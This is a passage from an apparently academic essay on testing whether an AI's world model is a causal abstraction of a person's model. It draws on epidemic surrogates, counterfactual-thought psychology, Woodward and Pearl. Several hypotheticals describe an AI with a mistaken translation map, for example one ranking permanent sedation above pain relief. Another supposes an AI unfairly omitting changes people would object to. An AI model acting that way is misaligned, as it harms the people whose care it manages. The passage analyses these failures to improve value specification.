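Janzing and Garrido Mejia reject the view that only actions matter. In their example of a box with knobs on the front, studying only the effects of turning the knobs would mean giving up on understanding what happens inside. In their theory, actions determine the causal arrows, but the arrows can connect variables that nobody sets directly. They leave open what makes an action elementary.

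### A surrogate for testing lockdowns

There is some experimental evidence on how restricting the set of interventions affects a coarse model. In *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023) studied simulators that model each person in a population separately. These simulators are slow, so researchers replace them with coarser models called surrogates. Dyer and colleagues require a surrogate to match the simulator only under feasible interventions relevant to a policymaker.

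The test case is an epidemic on a square grid, with one person in each cell. Everyone is susceptible, infected or recovered. A susceptible person with k infected neighbours catches the disease at the next step with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. An infected person recovers with probability β, and a recovered person becomes susceptible again with probability γ. A lockdown sets α to zero for about five steps, starting between steps 5 and 10.

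The state map τ counts how many people are in each condition at each step. Dyer and colleagues fixed τ in advance and trained a neural network to supply part of the intervention map ω. The network translates the simulator's α, β and γ into values for the surrogate. τ-abstraction would not let them choose ω separately from τ in this way.

The study compared three surrogates: a standard set of differential equations for epidemics, the same equations with a neural network added, and a neural network alone. It trained each surrogate twice, once on runs that varied only the initial infections and the three probabilities, and once on runs that also included lockdowns. The table gives the mean squared errors on new runs, all in the same units.

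| Surrogate | Tested with lockdowns: trained without them | Tested with lockdowns: trained with them | Tested without lockdowns: trained without them | Tested without lockdowns: trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | 22.4 | 8.2 | 4.4 | 18.4 |
| Equations and network | 18.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Network | 49.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

Leaving lockdowns out of training made errors roughly 3 to 14 times as large on the tests that included them. In one example, a lockdown sharply reduced infections in the simulator, but the combined surrogate trained without lockdowns predicted that infections would rise for a while and then return to about where they would have been without one. A policymaker who trusted that prediction might have rejected an effective policy. Dyer and colleagues call this training "observational" but admit that the name is wrong, because the training runs included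 many interventions on the starting conditions and probabilities, though no lockdowns.

Adding lockdowns to the training, however, made all three surrogates less accurate on runs without them. Dyer and colleagues call the drop minor and blame overfitting in the surrogates trained without lockdowns. That description fits the two surrogates with networks, whose errors rose by about 40%, but the error of the plain equations more than quadrupled. Those equations contain nothing to train, so only the intervention map could adjust. Similarly, a designer who must take a person's beliefs as they are can adjust only the translation. Requiring agreement on more interventions may then worsen agreement on those that people actually use, which is a reason to keep the set small.

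A policymaker can also give different interventions different weights. Dyer and colleagues average the error over a probability distribution on interventions, whereas Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the largest error. An average can hide a serious failure, because an intervention with a weight of one in a thousand can have an error up to a thousand times the average. Dyer and colleagues prove a limit on how often large errors occur when someone draws interventions at random from the distribution. But a planner looks for the intervention with the best predicted outcome, and it may pick one because the model is wrong about it.

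### Whose abilities, and when?

In the lockdown example, the policymaker both uses the coarse model and chooses the policy, so the policymaker's options are clearly the ones that count. When human values are transferred to an AI's world model, more than one party's options could count.

If the set includes only interventions that the person whose values are at stake can perform, it stays close to that person's experience, which was the main reason to trust the human model on those interventions. But the AI will often act through other people, and some of those actions may fall outside the set, such as arranging surgery for someone who could not operate. The rule also makes the test depend on a person's job. A surgeon and a clerk could have the same values and the same beliefs about the body, yet an AI model could pass the test for the clerk and fail it for the surgeon.

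Counting every intervention that any human can perform solves both problems and brings in surgery, vaccines and changes to interest rates. But most people know about interest rates from newspapers and have never set one, so the argument that they have tested this part of their picture of the world by acting is much weaker. Experiments also can't settle every disagreement about these interventions, because some would be wrong to perform, such as cutting off a city's electricity in January to find out whether two models agree. In such cases, researchers have to rely on what Holland calls natural experiments, in which circumstances impose the treatment.

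The set of performable interventions grows again if it includes what people can do with an AI's help, since they could then do whatever the AI can do on request. They have no experience of most of these changes. They could test some of them, but only by letting the AI carry them out. The performable set is then close to the set of changes the AI's own plans would bring about, and the original reasons for trusting the human model no longer apply.

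The set of interventions people can perform also depends on the date. Before 1922, no doctor could treat a diabetic patient with insulin. If the translation between the models is held fixed, each new ability adds a condition that the AI's model must meet, so a model that passed in 1921 might have failed a year later even though neither the AI nor anyone's values had changed. A designer could fix the set at some date, but then no test would cover abilities people gain later. The designer could instead retest whenever the set grows, which works if people invent the new technology and have time to study it. If the AI invents the technology while carrying out a plan, it may finish the plan before anyone retests the model.

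### Valuing what nobody can set

The main objection to the performable set is that people value things they can't set directly. For example, nobody can fix a friend's happiness at a chosen level while leaving everything else to run as usual.

A defender can reply that people affect happiness indirectly, through visits, phone calls and money. If the human model predicts that a visit will cheer up a lonely friend, the AI model has to predict a state that τ translates as "the friend is happy". The performable interventions therefore test happiness as an effect of what people do.

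But it doesn't test what happiness itself does. In one of Holland's examples, teachers can encourage students to study but can't make them. Suppose half the students are willing, meaning they study if and only if a teacher encourages them, and the rest never study. Willing students score 70 with encouragement and 50 without it, and the others score 50 either way. Studying might add the 20 points, or encouragement might give willing students confidence that adds them, while studying does nothing. Giving or withholding encouragement can't show which explanation is right, because the scores would be the same under both.

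In Holland's notation, we can rule out the confidence story by assuming that encouragement has no effect of its own on scores. With studying held fixed, a student would then get the same score with or without encouragement. Teachers who can only encourage can't hold studying fixed while changing encouragement for the willing students.

More ways of influencing the variable don't remove the problem. Let L stand for everything people can set, c for the context, H for a friend's happiness and M for something happiness affects, such as whether she keeps in touch with others. The human model has the equations

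H = f(L, c), M = g(H).

An AI model could instead have

H = f(L, c), M = g(f(L, c)).

In this AI model, happiness has no effect on M, but the model still gives the same H and M as the human model for every setting of L in every context. If people discover another way to cheer up the friend, it becomes part of L and enters both equations. The models differ only when something changes H by a route that neither L nor c includes, such as a drug that nobody has invented yet. The human model then predicts that the friend will keep in touch with others more, while the AI model predicts no change. If the person values these friendships, the AI will see no benefit in the drug.

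The translation can go wrong here as it did when τ labelled treated patients "well". If τ sets "happiness" by whether the friend has had company and support, the AI might choose a plan that gives her both but leaves her miserable.

A defender could appeal to simplicity. The AI model above has to repeat f inside its equation for M, and when f is complicated, a learning method that favours short equations will probably select M = g(H). This argument is reasonable when people can influence happiness in many ways, but much weaker when they have only one, since "well if treated" is as simple a rule as "well if free of pain". Even at its best, the argument supplements the tests in the performable set with an assumption about how the AI learns. Checking whether that assumption had picked the right equation would require knowing what would happen if H changed by itself, which people can imagine but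 can't bring about.

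## The interventions people can imagine

People can easily imagine raising a friend's happiness while leaving everything else to run as usual, though nobody can do it. They often imagine such changes and care about the results. Someone whose painkiller makes her drowsy may wish for one that doesn't, and she would prefer that drug to the real one even if chemists thought it impossible. If the allowed set includes only interventions people can carry out, preferences like hers go untested.

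A designer could instead require the human model and the AI model to agree on every intervention people can imagine. Nobody seems to have argued for this rule as a way to transfer values, so any argument for it has to draw on the philosophy of causation and the psychology of counterfactual thought.

### Relief without drowsiness

Human values seem to concern actions people can't take as well as those they can. In a series of experiments, *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* found that people thought someone could have a moral duty whether or not that person was able to fulfil it, but took ability into account when assigning blame.

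Even if the person's utility function u already includes these preferences, because it scores the state in which the patient is alert and free of pain, the AI still needs τ to identify which of its own states count as "alert and free of pain". Imagined interventions can show whether τ identifies them correctly.

Suppose the human model has three yes-or-no variables: T for taking the drug, R for relief and D for drowsiness. The person correctly believes that the drug causes both effects:

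T = context, R = T, D = T.

The AI model has the same T and D, a variable N for whether the pain has stopped, and a variable Q for whether the patient is resting quietly:

T = context, N = T, D = T, Q = D.

A good τ computes relief from N, while a bad one uses Q. If people can only give or withhold the drug, N and Q always have the same value, so the human and AI models agree under either τ. But if a person imagines taking the drug while something blocks the drowsiness, she expects relief. Under the good τ, the AI's model also maps to relief. Under the bad one, it maps to no relief, because the patient is no longer resting quietly.

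An AI with the bad τ would assign no benefit to a new drug that stopped pain but left the patient awake. It would also rate a plain sedative as highly as the painkiller for pain relief. The interventions people can perform would not expose the error until someone invented one of these drugs.

People's judgments about what caused a real event also depend on the alternatives they compare it with. *Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the psychology, describes a study about a runner who took a painkiller, became tired and lost a race. People who knew of another painkiller without side effects judged that the runner's drug had caused her fatigue and loss. People gave the drug less causal weight if the alternative would also have tired her.

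### Picturing and supposing

"Imaginable" can be read psychologically or conceptually. The psychological reading covers the changes people actually picture when they think about a situation, while the conceptual reading covers any change they could coherently suppose, whether or not it ever occurs to them.

An experiment in Kahneman and Tversky's *The Simulation Heuristic* (1981) shows the difference. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left five minutes ago. Of the students asked, 96% thought Mr. Tees would be more upset, although both men had expected to miss their flights and both did. Their explanation is that Mr. Tees can imagine arriving five minutes earlier more easily than Mr. Crane can imagine avoiding a 30-minute delay. They ask why Mr.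 Crane finds this harder, since he can presumably imagine even things that don't exist, such as unicorns.

On the conceptual reading, catching either flight is equally imaginable, and perhaps unicorns are imaginable too. On the psychological reading, the set of imaginable interventions is more likely to include catching Mr. Tees's flight than catching the other.

### How possible must an intervention be?

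Woodward's interventionist theory of causation offers the most developed guide to the conceptual reading, though he designed it to explain causal claims. Woodward (2007) counts X as a total cause of Y if and only if some intervention on X alone would change Y, for some values of the other variables. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for a process I to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

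- I alone determines X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I doesn't directly cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X causes I.
- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

None of these conditions requires an intervention to be something people can do. Suppose someone wonders whether being happier would make a lonely friend keep in touch with others. Visiting her isn't a suitable intervention on her happiness, because the visit could revive her social habits even if it didn't cheer her up. Paying for a holiday with old friends has the same flaw, and everything else people can do for her may have it too. The question still has an answer on Woodward's theory if a suitable intervention is possible.

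How possible an intervention has to be is disputed. Woodward discusses the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any physical process that changed the moon's pull, such as bringing another massive body nearby, might also disturb the tides directly, so perhaps no physically possible process meets the four conditions. Woodward still counts the intervention as possible, because Newtonian theory reliably predicts what the tides would do if the moon's pull changed.

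He excludes changes that nobody can coherently describe. A modeller could define a variable "animal" with the values lizard, kitten and raven, but we have no coherent idea of what it would mean for the same animal to change from a raven into a kitten.

Pearl, like Beckers and Halpern, usually defines an intervention without asking what could bring the change about. A modeller can then set "animal" to "kitten" and conclude that the animal has warm blood. If a designer counts every such setting as imaginable, the conceptual reading covers the same interventions as the full set, so it needs a restriction like Woodward's to be a separate proposal.

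Some philosophers doubt that the restriction is clear or sound. Many true causal claims concern causes on which nobody has ever intervened, so Woodward relies on merely possible interventions. Marcellesi argues that their status makes the theory inadequate and hard to repair. Henning Strandin finds a critical ambiguity in the phrase "possible intervention" and traces it partly to two ways of describing interventions in scientific theories of causal inference.

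A designer can set aside what makes causal claims true but still needs a rule for which suppositions to admit. Woodward's rule admits a supposition only if a well-grounded theory predicts its outcome. Newton's theory does this for the tides, but no theory does it nearly as well for friendship or grief, so a strict version of the rule would exclude much of what people care about most. A designer could instead admit any supposition that the person can follow without contradiction. This would admit suppositions about friendship, but the person's predictions about them could easily be wrong, and an AI's model would have to make the same mistakes to pass the test for causal abstraction.

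Suppositions that turn out to be impossible raise a further problem. In Robert Stalnaker's and David Lewis's theories of counterfactuals, a conditional with an impossible "if" clause is automatically true, so a test built on one would accept any answer from an AI model. But a causal model's equations can produce a definite result even for an impossible supposition, so a test built on them could reject an AI model over something that can't happen.

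### How people undo an accident

On the psychological reading, we find out what belongs in the set by experiment. Kahneman and Tversky told students about Mr. Jones, a banker who dies on his way home when a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs hits his car at an intersection. Mr. Jones had just braked for an amber light that he could easily have driven through. In one version, he leaves work at his regular time but takes an unusual route along the shore. In the other, he takes his regular route but leaves early. The students completed the thought "If only..." as his family and friends might have. The table shows the counts of their first completions.

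| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| The route | 33 | 8 |
| The time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| Stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| The boy's presence | 13 | 18 |
| Something else | 3 | 1 |

(The columns add up to 65 and 62, slightly more than the 62 and 61 students reported in the text.)

Students usually restored what was normal. Kahneman and Tversky call a change "downhill" if it removes something surprising from a story and "uphill" if it adds something unlikely. Uphill changes were rare. No student replaced one arbitrary value with another that was just as likely, for example by writing that Mr. Jones would have lived if he had reached the intersection two or three seconds earlier.

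An AI trying to save Mr. Jones might delay him for a few seconds by holding a lift door, since that is easier than persuading him to give up a drive along the sea. If a designer built the allowed set of interventions from the students' answers, no test would check whether the AI model and the human model agreed about such a delay.

People also tend to change whatever they are paying attention to. Another version of the story named the boy Tom and said he had grabbed the truck's keys from a table during a quarrel with his father. When students answered for Tom's relatives, 68% removed him from the scene, mostly by making the keys unavailable. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

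Later studies found more such regularities. According to Byrne, the events people tend to change in imagination are those someone could control, actions rather than failures to act, and the latest in a series of independent events. People rarely wish that humans were immortal so that a neighbour would have survived a car crash. These tendencies appear across cultures, though the topics people think about vary.

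Most of this research concerns "if only" thoughts about the past, in which people know the outcome and look for a change that would have prevented it. Byrne notes that psychologists have done much less work on "what if" thoughts, in which people start with a change and consider what would follow. The consistency condition between the two models also starts with a change. The experiments show which changes come to mind easily, but they may be a poor guide to what people can imagine about an AI's plans for the future.

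### Reasoning backwards from a change

People may also imagine something other than the intervention a designer has in mind. In an experiment by Lance Rips that Byrne reviews, participants read about a device in which component A or component B could start component C, and C then started D. They had to say what would have been true if C hadn't operated. An intervention that switched C off would leave A running, but the participants reasoned backwards and concluded that A wouldn't have operated either.

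Kahneman and Tversky noticed a similar ambiguity in questions about politics. Someone asked to suppose that there is a civil war in Saudi Arabia could change their other assumptions only as much as consistency requires, or could first revise their picture of the country to make a war unsurprising and then work out the consequences. Kahneman and Tversky left open which approach people should take.

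The ambiguity matters when a designer asks a person to imagine that a medicine failed to relieve a patient's pain. The person may conclude that the patient never took it. If the designer recorded this answer as the effect of setting relief to 0, the human model would be wrong, because an intervention on relief can't change whether the patient took the medicine. The designer could instead ask about a patient who took the medicine as usual and then received something that blocked its effect.

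### Immoral acts

Moral judgement also affects which acts seem possible. In *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) asked people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk (Harvard Gazette, 2017) to judge whether various acts were possible, either quickly or after reflection. TheScienceBreaker's *By default people treat immoral actions as impossible* reports that participants who had to answer quickly called immoral or irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time, but rarely did so after reflection. For ordinary acts such as taking a taxi, speed made no real difference.

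According to a first-person account of the studies on the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2017), the effect was weaker for irrational acts than for immoral ones. It also appeared when people were asked what someone "could", "might" or "may" do. When people judged whether someone had been forced to act, they seemed to rely on their quick sense of what was possible rather than their considered view. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the moral effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers collect data.

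These results don't show that people fail to picture immoral acts. Participants had just read a description of each act, so they could presumably picture it even when they called it impossible, and in most of the quick answers they accepted that immoral acts were possible. *How we know what not to think*, a review by Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), is more relevant to what comes to mind unprompted. It found that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable, and an AI's most harmful plan could easily be neither.

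Not considering immoral acts is normally a good habit. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette that a practical way to decide is to treat such acts as impossible and spend time only on options worth considering. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, a philosophical paper on moral imagination, observes that people choosing how to spend an afternoon don't consider burning parked cars, and that nobody normally calls this a lack of imagination.

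People can safely ignore an option because they are also the ones choosing. Someone who never thinks of burning cars won't burn any. An AI can still plan an intervention that was left out of the allowed set and score its outcome with u(τ(s)), but the omission removes the test that might have shown the score to be wrong.

A family discussing the care of an elderly man in pain might compare different drugs, physiotherapy and a better bed. They are unlikely to consider keeping him unconscious for the rest of his life. If the designer tests τ only on the options the family thought of, τ may pass even though the AI mistakes resting quietly for relief. The AI may then rank permanent sedation above all of those options, although the family would have rejected it at once if someone had mentioned it.

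On the conceptual reading, the set of interventions people can imagine includes permanent sedation, because anyone can coherently suppose it. This is the main reason to prefer that reading, but it also means the designer can't find the set by asking people what comes to mind.

### Beyond the human model's variables

People can imagine changes that their model has no variable for, so the imaginable set does not lie between the performable set and the full set. Byrne reports that when people undo an event such as a car accident, they more often add something new than remove something that was there. They say "if only he had worn a seatbelt" more readily than "if only he had not gone out". If the human model of the accident contains only the route, the time, the light and the truck, no assignment of values to those variables puts a seatbelt on the driver, so the full set leaves out a change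 that people imagine easily.

A defender of the full set could say, probably correctly, that the person knew about seatbelts all along and the designer's human model was incomplete. A complete model would have to contain everything the person might consider in a situation, and nobody knows how to write all of that down. If the designer adds variables whenever the person thinks of something new, the human model changes during the test. An AI model that passed with four variables has to be tested again with five, and it may need a new τ.

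People can also imagine combinations that can't occur. Someone may picture the town with ten happy children and no happy residents, forgetting that children are residents. Under τ-abstraction, including this combination in the set of interventions would disqualify an accurate AI model. On the conceptual reading it doesn't belong in the set, but someone has to notice the contradiction to exclude it. That is easy here but much harder in a model with hundreds of variables.

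### Asking people what they can imagine

The simplest way to find out which interventions people can imagine is to ask an open question and record the answers, as Kahneman and Tversky did, but the answers vary little. In the first two versions of the accident story, all but four completions fell into the same four categories, so asking more people the same question would mostly produce the same answers. Asking people to answer for someone else affected by the event works better, as the version with Tom's relatives showed.

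Byrne also describes experiments in which each of the usual tendencies disappeared once people were prompted with another possibility. In one, a gambler who usually placed medium bets placed a small one and lost out. Readers who learned that a large bet would have turned out better wished he had placed that bet rather than his usual medium one. Taking part in an event can also change what people imagine. Participants who chose between envelopes and then failed to solve the sum inside wished for more time or for pen and paper, whereas people who only read about the task wished for a different envelope.

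So the omissions are often repairable, and the studies of immoral acts show that time to reflect also helps. But according to Byrne, people who repeatedly imagined a different course for an episode in their own past came to find it less plausible, even as they pictured it more easily and in more detail. If the designer counts only interventions people find plausible, long reflection could shrink the set. People can also hold only a few possibilities in mind at once, which limits how complicated an imagined change can be.

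A designer could go through the human model's variables one by one and ask whether the person can suppose each change, rather than rely on what comes to mind. Ten yes-or-no variables allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible interventions, because each variable can be left alone or set to either value. Asking about one intervention a minute would take 984 hours, so the designer has to select which ones to ask about. Likely or pleasant cases shouldn't dominate the selection, since people think of those without help.

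The wording of the questions matters as much as the choice of interventions. Phillips and Cushman's results suggest that asking "Is this possible?" invites a moral answer. It is better to ask whether the person can suppose the change, then what would happen next, and then how good the result would be. Someone might easily suppose that everyone lived to 300 but have no idea what families would be like. The designer can then leave that intervention out instead of making the person guess and requiring every AI model to match the guess. The person can still say how good a fully described outcome would be, because that requires no prediction.

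An AI could supply the prompts by describing changes its own plans might cause, such as the few seconds' delay that no student thought of or the sedation that the family never considered. But the person would then depend on the AI to describe those changes fairly and to mention the ones the person would object to.

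## Every setting of the human model's variables

Strong abstraction requires the human model and the AI model to agree on every assignment of values to every subset of the human model's variables. A designer who uses this full set doesn't have to ask people which interventions they can imagine, or choose the questions to ask. With ten yes-or-no variables, the set contains 59,049 interventions, including those that nobody can carry out and those that would never occur to anyone.

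### The case for testing everything

In the definition that Xia and Bareinboim use, a causal model's equations determine the outcome of every intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out. The model also determines the probability of joint claims about several interventions, such as that a patient would recover with a drug and would not recover without it. Two models that agree about giving and withholding a medicine but disagree about what pain relief does by itself are therefore different models, even if no one ever finds another way to relieve pain.

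With the full set, the designer also doesn't have to draw up a list, so the tests can't miss an intervention the designer didn't think of. The person doesn't have to answer for all 59,049 interventions, because those answers follow from the human model's equations. If the designer knows the causal order of the ten variables and keeps the context fixed, the person gives one answer for the first variable, two for the second, four for the third, and so on up to 512 for the tenth. That makes 1,023 answers, which take about 17 hours at one a minute, compared with 984 hours for asking about every intervention. If no variable has more than three direct causes, 63 answers are enough.

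Finally, the full set rules out AI models that match the person's model only in familiar situations. In the medicine example, four candidates passed under the performable set and one under the full set. An AI with new abilities is likely to bring about unfamiliar situations, so a mismatch in those situations could affect its plans.

One weakness of this case is that the equations in a person's model must return a value for every combination of inputs, even when the person has no answer. Someone may have no idea how a friend who was perfectly happy but had lost her memory would treat her family, yet the full set requires the designer to include that setting.

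### Pearl's defence of do(x)

Holland and Hernán would object that many of these settings don't correspond to any experiment. Judea Pearl has replied to this kind of objection. He writes do(x) for an intervention that sets a variable X to the value x.

*Does Obesity Shorten Life?* responds to Hernán's objection to asking how obesity affects mortality. Pearl accepts that diet and exercise can produce the same weight but different risks of death. But he says do(obesity) refers to a minimal, hypothetical change in the body itself, which doesn't involve diet or exercise. He compares it to tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without changing its volume, temperature or quantity, yet it makes sense to ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

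The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele finds some of these changes harder to imagine than others. In a passage quoted on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015), he says we can easily imagine a patient taking pill A instead of pill B with everything else unchanged, but it is harder to imagine what else would have had to be different if yesterday's temperature had been 30 degrees instead of 40. Pearl would keep the wind, the air pressure and the weather in nearby towns as they were, and change only the temperature.

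Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, explains why such quantities are useful. Let X be cholesterol and Y life expectancy, and suppose a diet I affects Y only through X, with no hidden common causes. Then

E[Y | do(I)] = Σₓ P(x | do(I)) · E[Y | do(x)].

The left-hand side is the expected result of something people can do. The right-hand side combines what the diet does to cholesterol with what cholesterol does to life expectancy. The second factor, E[Y | do(x)], is the same for every treatment that works only through cholesterol, including ones that don't exist yet. If this factor doesn't vary with x, there is no point in looking for better ways to lower cholesterol to lengthen life. Pearl adds that do(x) can also serve as a purely mathematical step towards a result people can test, as complex numbers do in other calculations.

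The same formula gives the best reason for a transfer of values to include settings that nobody can bring about. A friend's happiness can take the place of cholesterol, and how often she sees other people can take the place of life expectancy. Suppose a plan works only through her happiness. If the person and the AI agree on how the plan would change her happiness, and on the effects of do(happiness), they also agree on how the plan would change how often she sees other people. This is true even if the plan uses a drug nobody has invented. Pearl makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. He argues that without a causal model, such a program can work out the consequences of the actions it tried in training, but not of any others.

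He also argues that claims about do(x) are testable. In one of his examples, I affects Y only through X, and a hidden factor influences both I and Y. If this model is right, a formula gives the effect of I on Y from observations alone. Researchers can then test the model without setting X, by randomising I and measuring its effect on Y directly. If the two results differ, the model is wrong.

Pearl's arguments show that these settings have a meaning and that evidence can bear on them. But he is defending scientific models, which researchers can revise when a test fails. If a designer takes the human model exactly as the person holds it, requiring the full set of settings can rule out an accurate AI model, as in the medicine example. Pearl's reply to Hernán also treats obesity as a collection of bodily factors that body mass index only roughly represents, and everyday concepts such as happiness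 are seldom that precise.

### Which variables and which values

"Every setting" could mean every choice of which variables to set, or every choice of variables and their values. Lorenz and Tull distinguish abstract queries, which say which variables to set but leave the values open, from concrete queries, which also specify the values. For example, "set the patient's pain relief" is an abstract query, which becomes concrete when the value is specified, as in "set the patient's pain relief to 0". The medicine model has three yes-or-no variables, so it allows 8 abstract queries about interventions and 27 concrete ones.

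A designer who includes an abstract query must test every value of the variables it sets. Suppose a human model represents happiness as a whole number from 0 to 10. With concrete queries, the designer can test levels 4 to 7, which the person has often seen, and leave out the extremes. With abstract queries, the designer must either test all eleven levels or never set happiness.

An abstract query needs one set of AI variables that works for every value of the human variable, whereas concrete queries can use a different part of the AI model for each value. An abstract query is therefore a better test of whether the AI model has anything that plays the role of happiness, rather than a collection of unrelated ways to make τ output a particular level. Constructive abstraction meets the requirement for a single set because each human variable has its own block of AI variables. Lorenz and Tull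 think that the usual definitions of causal abstraction, although normally stated in concrete terms, are more fundamentally about abstract queries.

### A picture with four pixels

Some settings of a human model have no counterpart in any AI model, as Beckers and Halpern showed with a 100-by-100 grid of pixels. A two-by-two grid is small enough to check completely. Let U be the number of black pixels in the top row and L the number in the left column. Each count can be 0, 1 or 2, so there are nine pairs (U, L). The table shows how many of the 16 possible pictures have each pair.

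| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| U = 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| U = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two of the nine pairs of values never occur. The top row and left column share the top-left pixel, so one can't be all white while the other is all black. The state map τ therefore reaches only seven pairs, so it isn't surjective and the coarse model can't be a strong abstraction. Under the rule by which τ determines ω, even doing nothing has no translation, because the coarse model allows all nine pairs and the pictures produce only seven.

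It is also impossible to set one count without restricting the other. Setting U to 0 should leave L free to be 0, 1 or 2, but no picture has U = 0 and L = 2. Similarly, no picture has U = 2 and L = 0. All three pairs with U = 1 occur, but setting U to 1 means making one of the top pixels black and the other white. L can then only be 1 or 2 if the left one is black, and only 0 or 1 if the right one is.

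The town's counts of happy residents and happy children overlap in the same way. Suppose a village has four people: Anna is a parent and a teacher, Ben is only a parent, Carol is only a teacher, and Dan is neither. The numbers of happy parents and happy teachers then have the same seven possible pairs as in the small grid.

### When every setting has a counterpart

Two other examples from Beckers and Halpern fail to be strong abstractions for a different reason. In one, an object's velocity, height and mass determine its kinetic and potential energy. Beckers and Halpern say that this example meets neither of the extra requirements for strong abstraction, but every setting of the two energies has a counterpart. Fixing the velocity and mass sets only the kinetic energy, and fixing the height and mass sets only the potential energy.

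But these counterparts have different effects. An object with a mass of 1 kilogram, moving at 1 metre per second at a height of 1 metre, has a potential energy of 9.81 joules. Setting its speed to 2 and its mass to 1 gives it a kinetic energy of 2 joules and leaves the potential energy unchanged. Setting its speed to 1 and its mass to 4 also gives it a kinetic energy of 2 joules, but raises the potential energy to 39.24 joules. Both changes translate as "set the kinetic energy to 2", so the coarse model can predict only one of the two potential energies.

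The other example has three low-level variables, which Beckers and Halpern leave without an interpretation. Let X₁ be 1 if Anna's stove is lit, X₂ be 1 if Ben's stove is lit, and X₃ be 1 if the central heating is on. The human model contains only whether Anna's room is warm (Y₁) and whether Ben's is (Y₂), and τ is

Y₁ = X₁ or X₃, Y₂ = X₂ or X₃.

All nine interventions on the human model have counterparts. For example, lighting Anna's stove translates as making her room warm, while both putting out her stove and switching off the central heating, as a single intervention, translates as making it cold.

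But switching off the central heating by itself translates to no intervention in the human model, because every combination of warm and cold rooms is still possible. If the heating was on and both stoves were out, switching the heating off turns both rooms from warm to cold. The human model would have to predict both outcomes, warm and cold, from the same context without any intervention.

This example also shows the difference between abstract and concrete queries. Each concrete setting of Anna's room has a counterpart, but no single set of AI variables works for both values. Her stove alone can't make the room cold if the central heating is on. Adding the heating to the set doesn't help, because switching it on warms Ben's room too.

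Beckers and Halpern solve this by allowing only low-level interventions that include switching off the central heating, which excludes even doing nothing. The two models then agree on all nine human-level interventions. An AI model can therefore agree with the person on every setting of the human model without being tested on a building with the heating on. Strong abstraction prevents this by also requiring agreement on every low-level change that τ can translate. But because the person forgot about the central heating, strong abstraction rejects a τ that correctly identifies which rooms are warm.

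### Causal models with constraints

In an ordinary causal model, an intervention can set all the variables at once to any values. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) extends these models to include combinations of variables for which this makes no sense. For example, if total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180. The extended model adds a set C of permitted combinations of contexts and states.

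An intervention then has a solution only if some permitted state satisfies all the remaining equations. A claim about the intervention is true if it holds in every solution, so if there are no solutions, every claim is true, including contradictory ones. For the four pixels, C would contain only states with one of the seven possible pairs. The designer could keep "set U to 0 and L to 2" on the list, but it would test nothing because it would have no solution.

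Some changes that people can make also have no solution at first. Suppose all four pixels are black and someone sets U to 0. The equation for L still gives 2, but C forbids U = 0 together with L = 2. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation and lets the constraints determine its value. Once L is disconnected, it can be 0 or 1. They call an intervention with several solutions ambiguous.

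An intervention's meaning can depend on which variables someone disconnects. Another of their examples is a point on a plane, described both by its horizontal and vertical position and by its distance and angle from the origin. Setting the horizontal position could mean sliding the point sideways, moving it along the line joining it to the origin, or rotating it around the origin. Each corresponds to disconnecting a different pair of variables.

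Beckers and colleagues note that a single model with constraints can contain both models in an abstraction, with τ as the constraint that links them. In that model, interventions outside the allowed set have no solution. They say it would be useful to understand more systematically which interventions are meaningful and have solutions. Until then, the designer has to decide what belongs in C.

Their approach may also help when a person has no opinion. They mention an extension in which an equation returns a set of values instead of one. A designer could use it to record that, as far as the person knows, the friend without her memory might treat her family in several ways. An AI model would then only have to predict one of those ways.

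### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to drop the impossible settings, so that the seven pairs are the only states of the coarse model. Then τ is surjective, and doing nothing has a translation again. Setting either count to 0 or 2 now has a translation too, since whitening the top row leaves L at 0 or 1, the only values that occur with U = 0. Setting either count to 1 still has no translation.

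But a translation doesn't guarantee agreement. Both counts are 1 if only the top-left pixel is black, and also if only the top-right and bottom-left pixels are. Whitening the top row lowers L to 0 in the first picture but leaves it at 1 in the second, so a person who knew only the counts couldn't predict L in both cases.

The designer should drop a setting as impossible only for reasons that don't depend on τ, such as the fact that Anna is both a parent and a teacher. In the example of the painkiller that causes drowsiness, suppose τ computes both relief and drowsiness from the AI's variable for drowsiness. τ then maps no state of the AI model to relief without drowsiness. If the designer drops every test whose expected result τ can't produce, this τ passes, because the test it would fail is among those dropped.

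Another repair is to redefine the human variables. Beckers and Halpern use a single count of the black pixels in both halves, which loses information. A designer can keep that information by dividing overlapping variables into parts that don't overlap. In the small grid, these parts are the top-left, top-right and bottom-left pixels. All eight combinations of their values are possible, and U and L can be computed from them, so a utility function that depends on U and L can still be evaluated. Xia and Bareinboim avoid the problem by building each high-level variable from its own non-overlapping cluster of low-level variables.

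The drawback is that the new variables may mean little to the person. Eight overlapping groups of villagers can divide into as many as 255 non-overlapping parts. Someone may have a good idea of what makes teachers happy but no separate view about teachers who are also parents, tenants and choir members. The designer would have to make up most of the equations, and the result would no longer be the person's own model.

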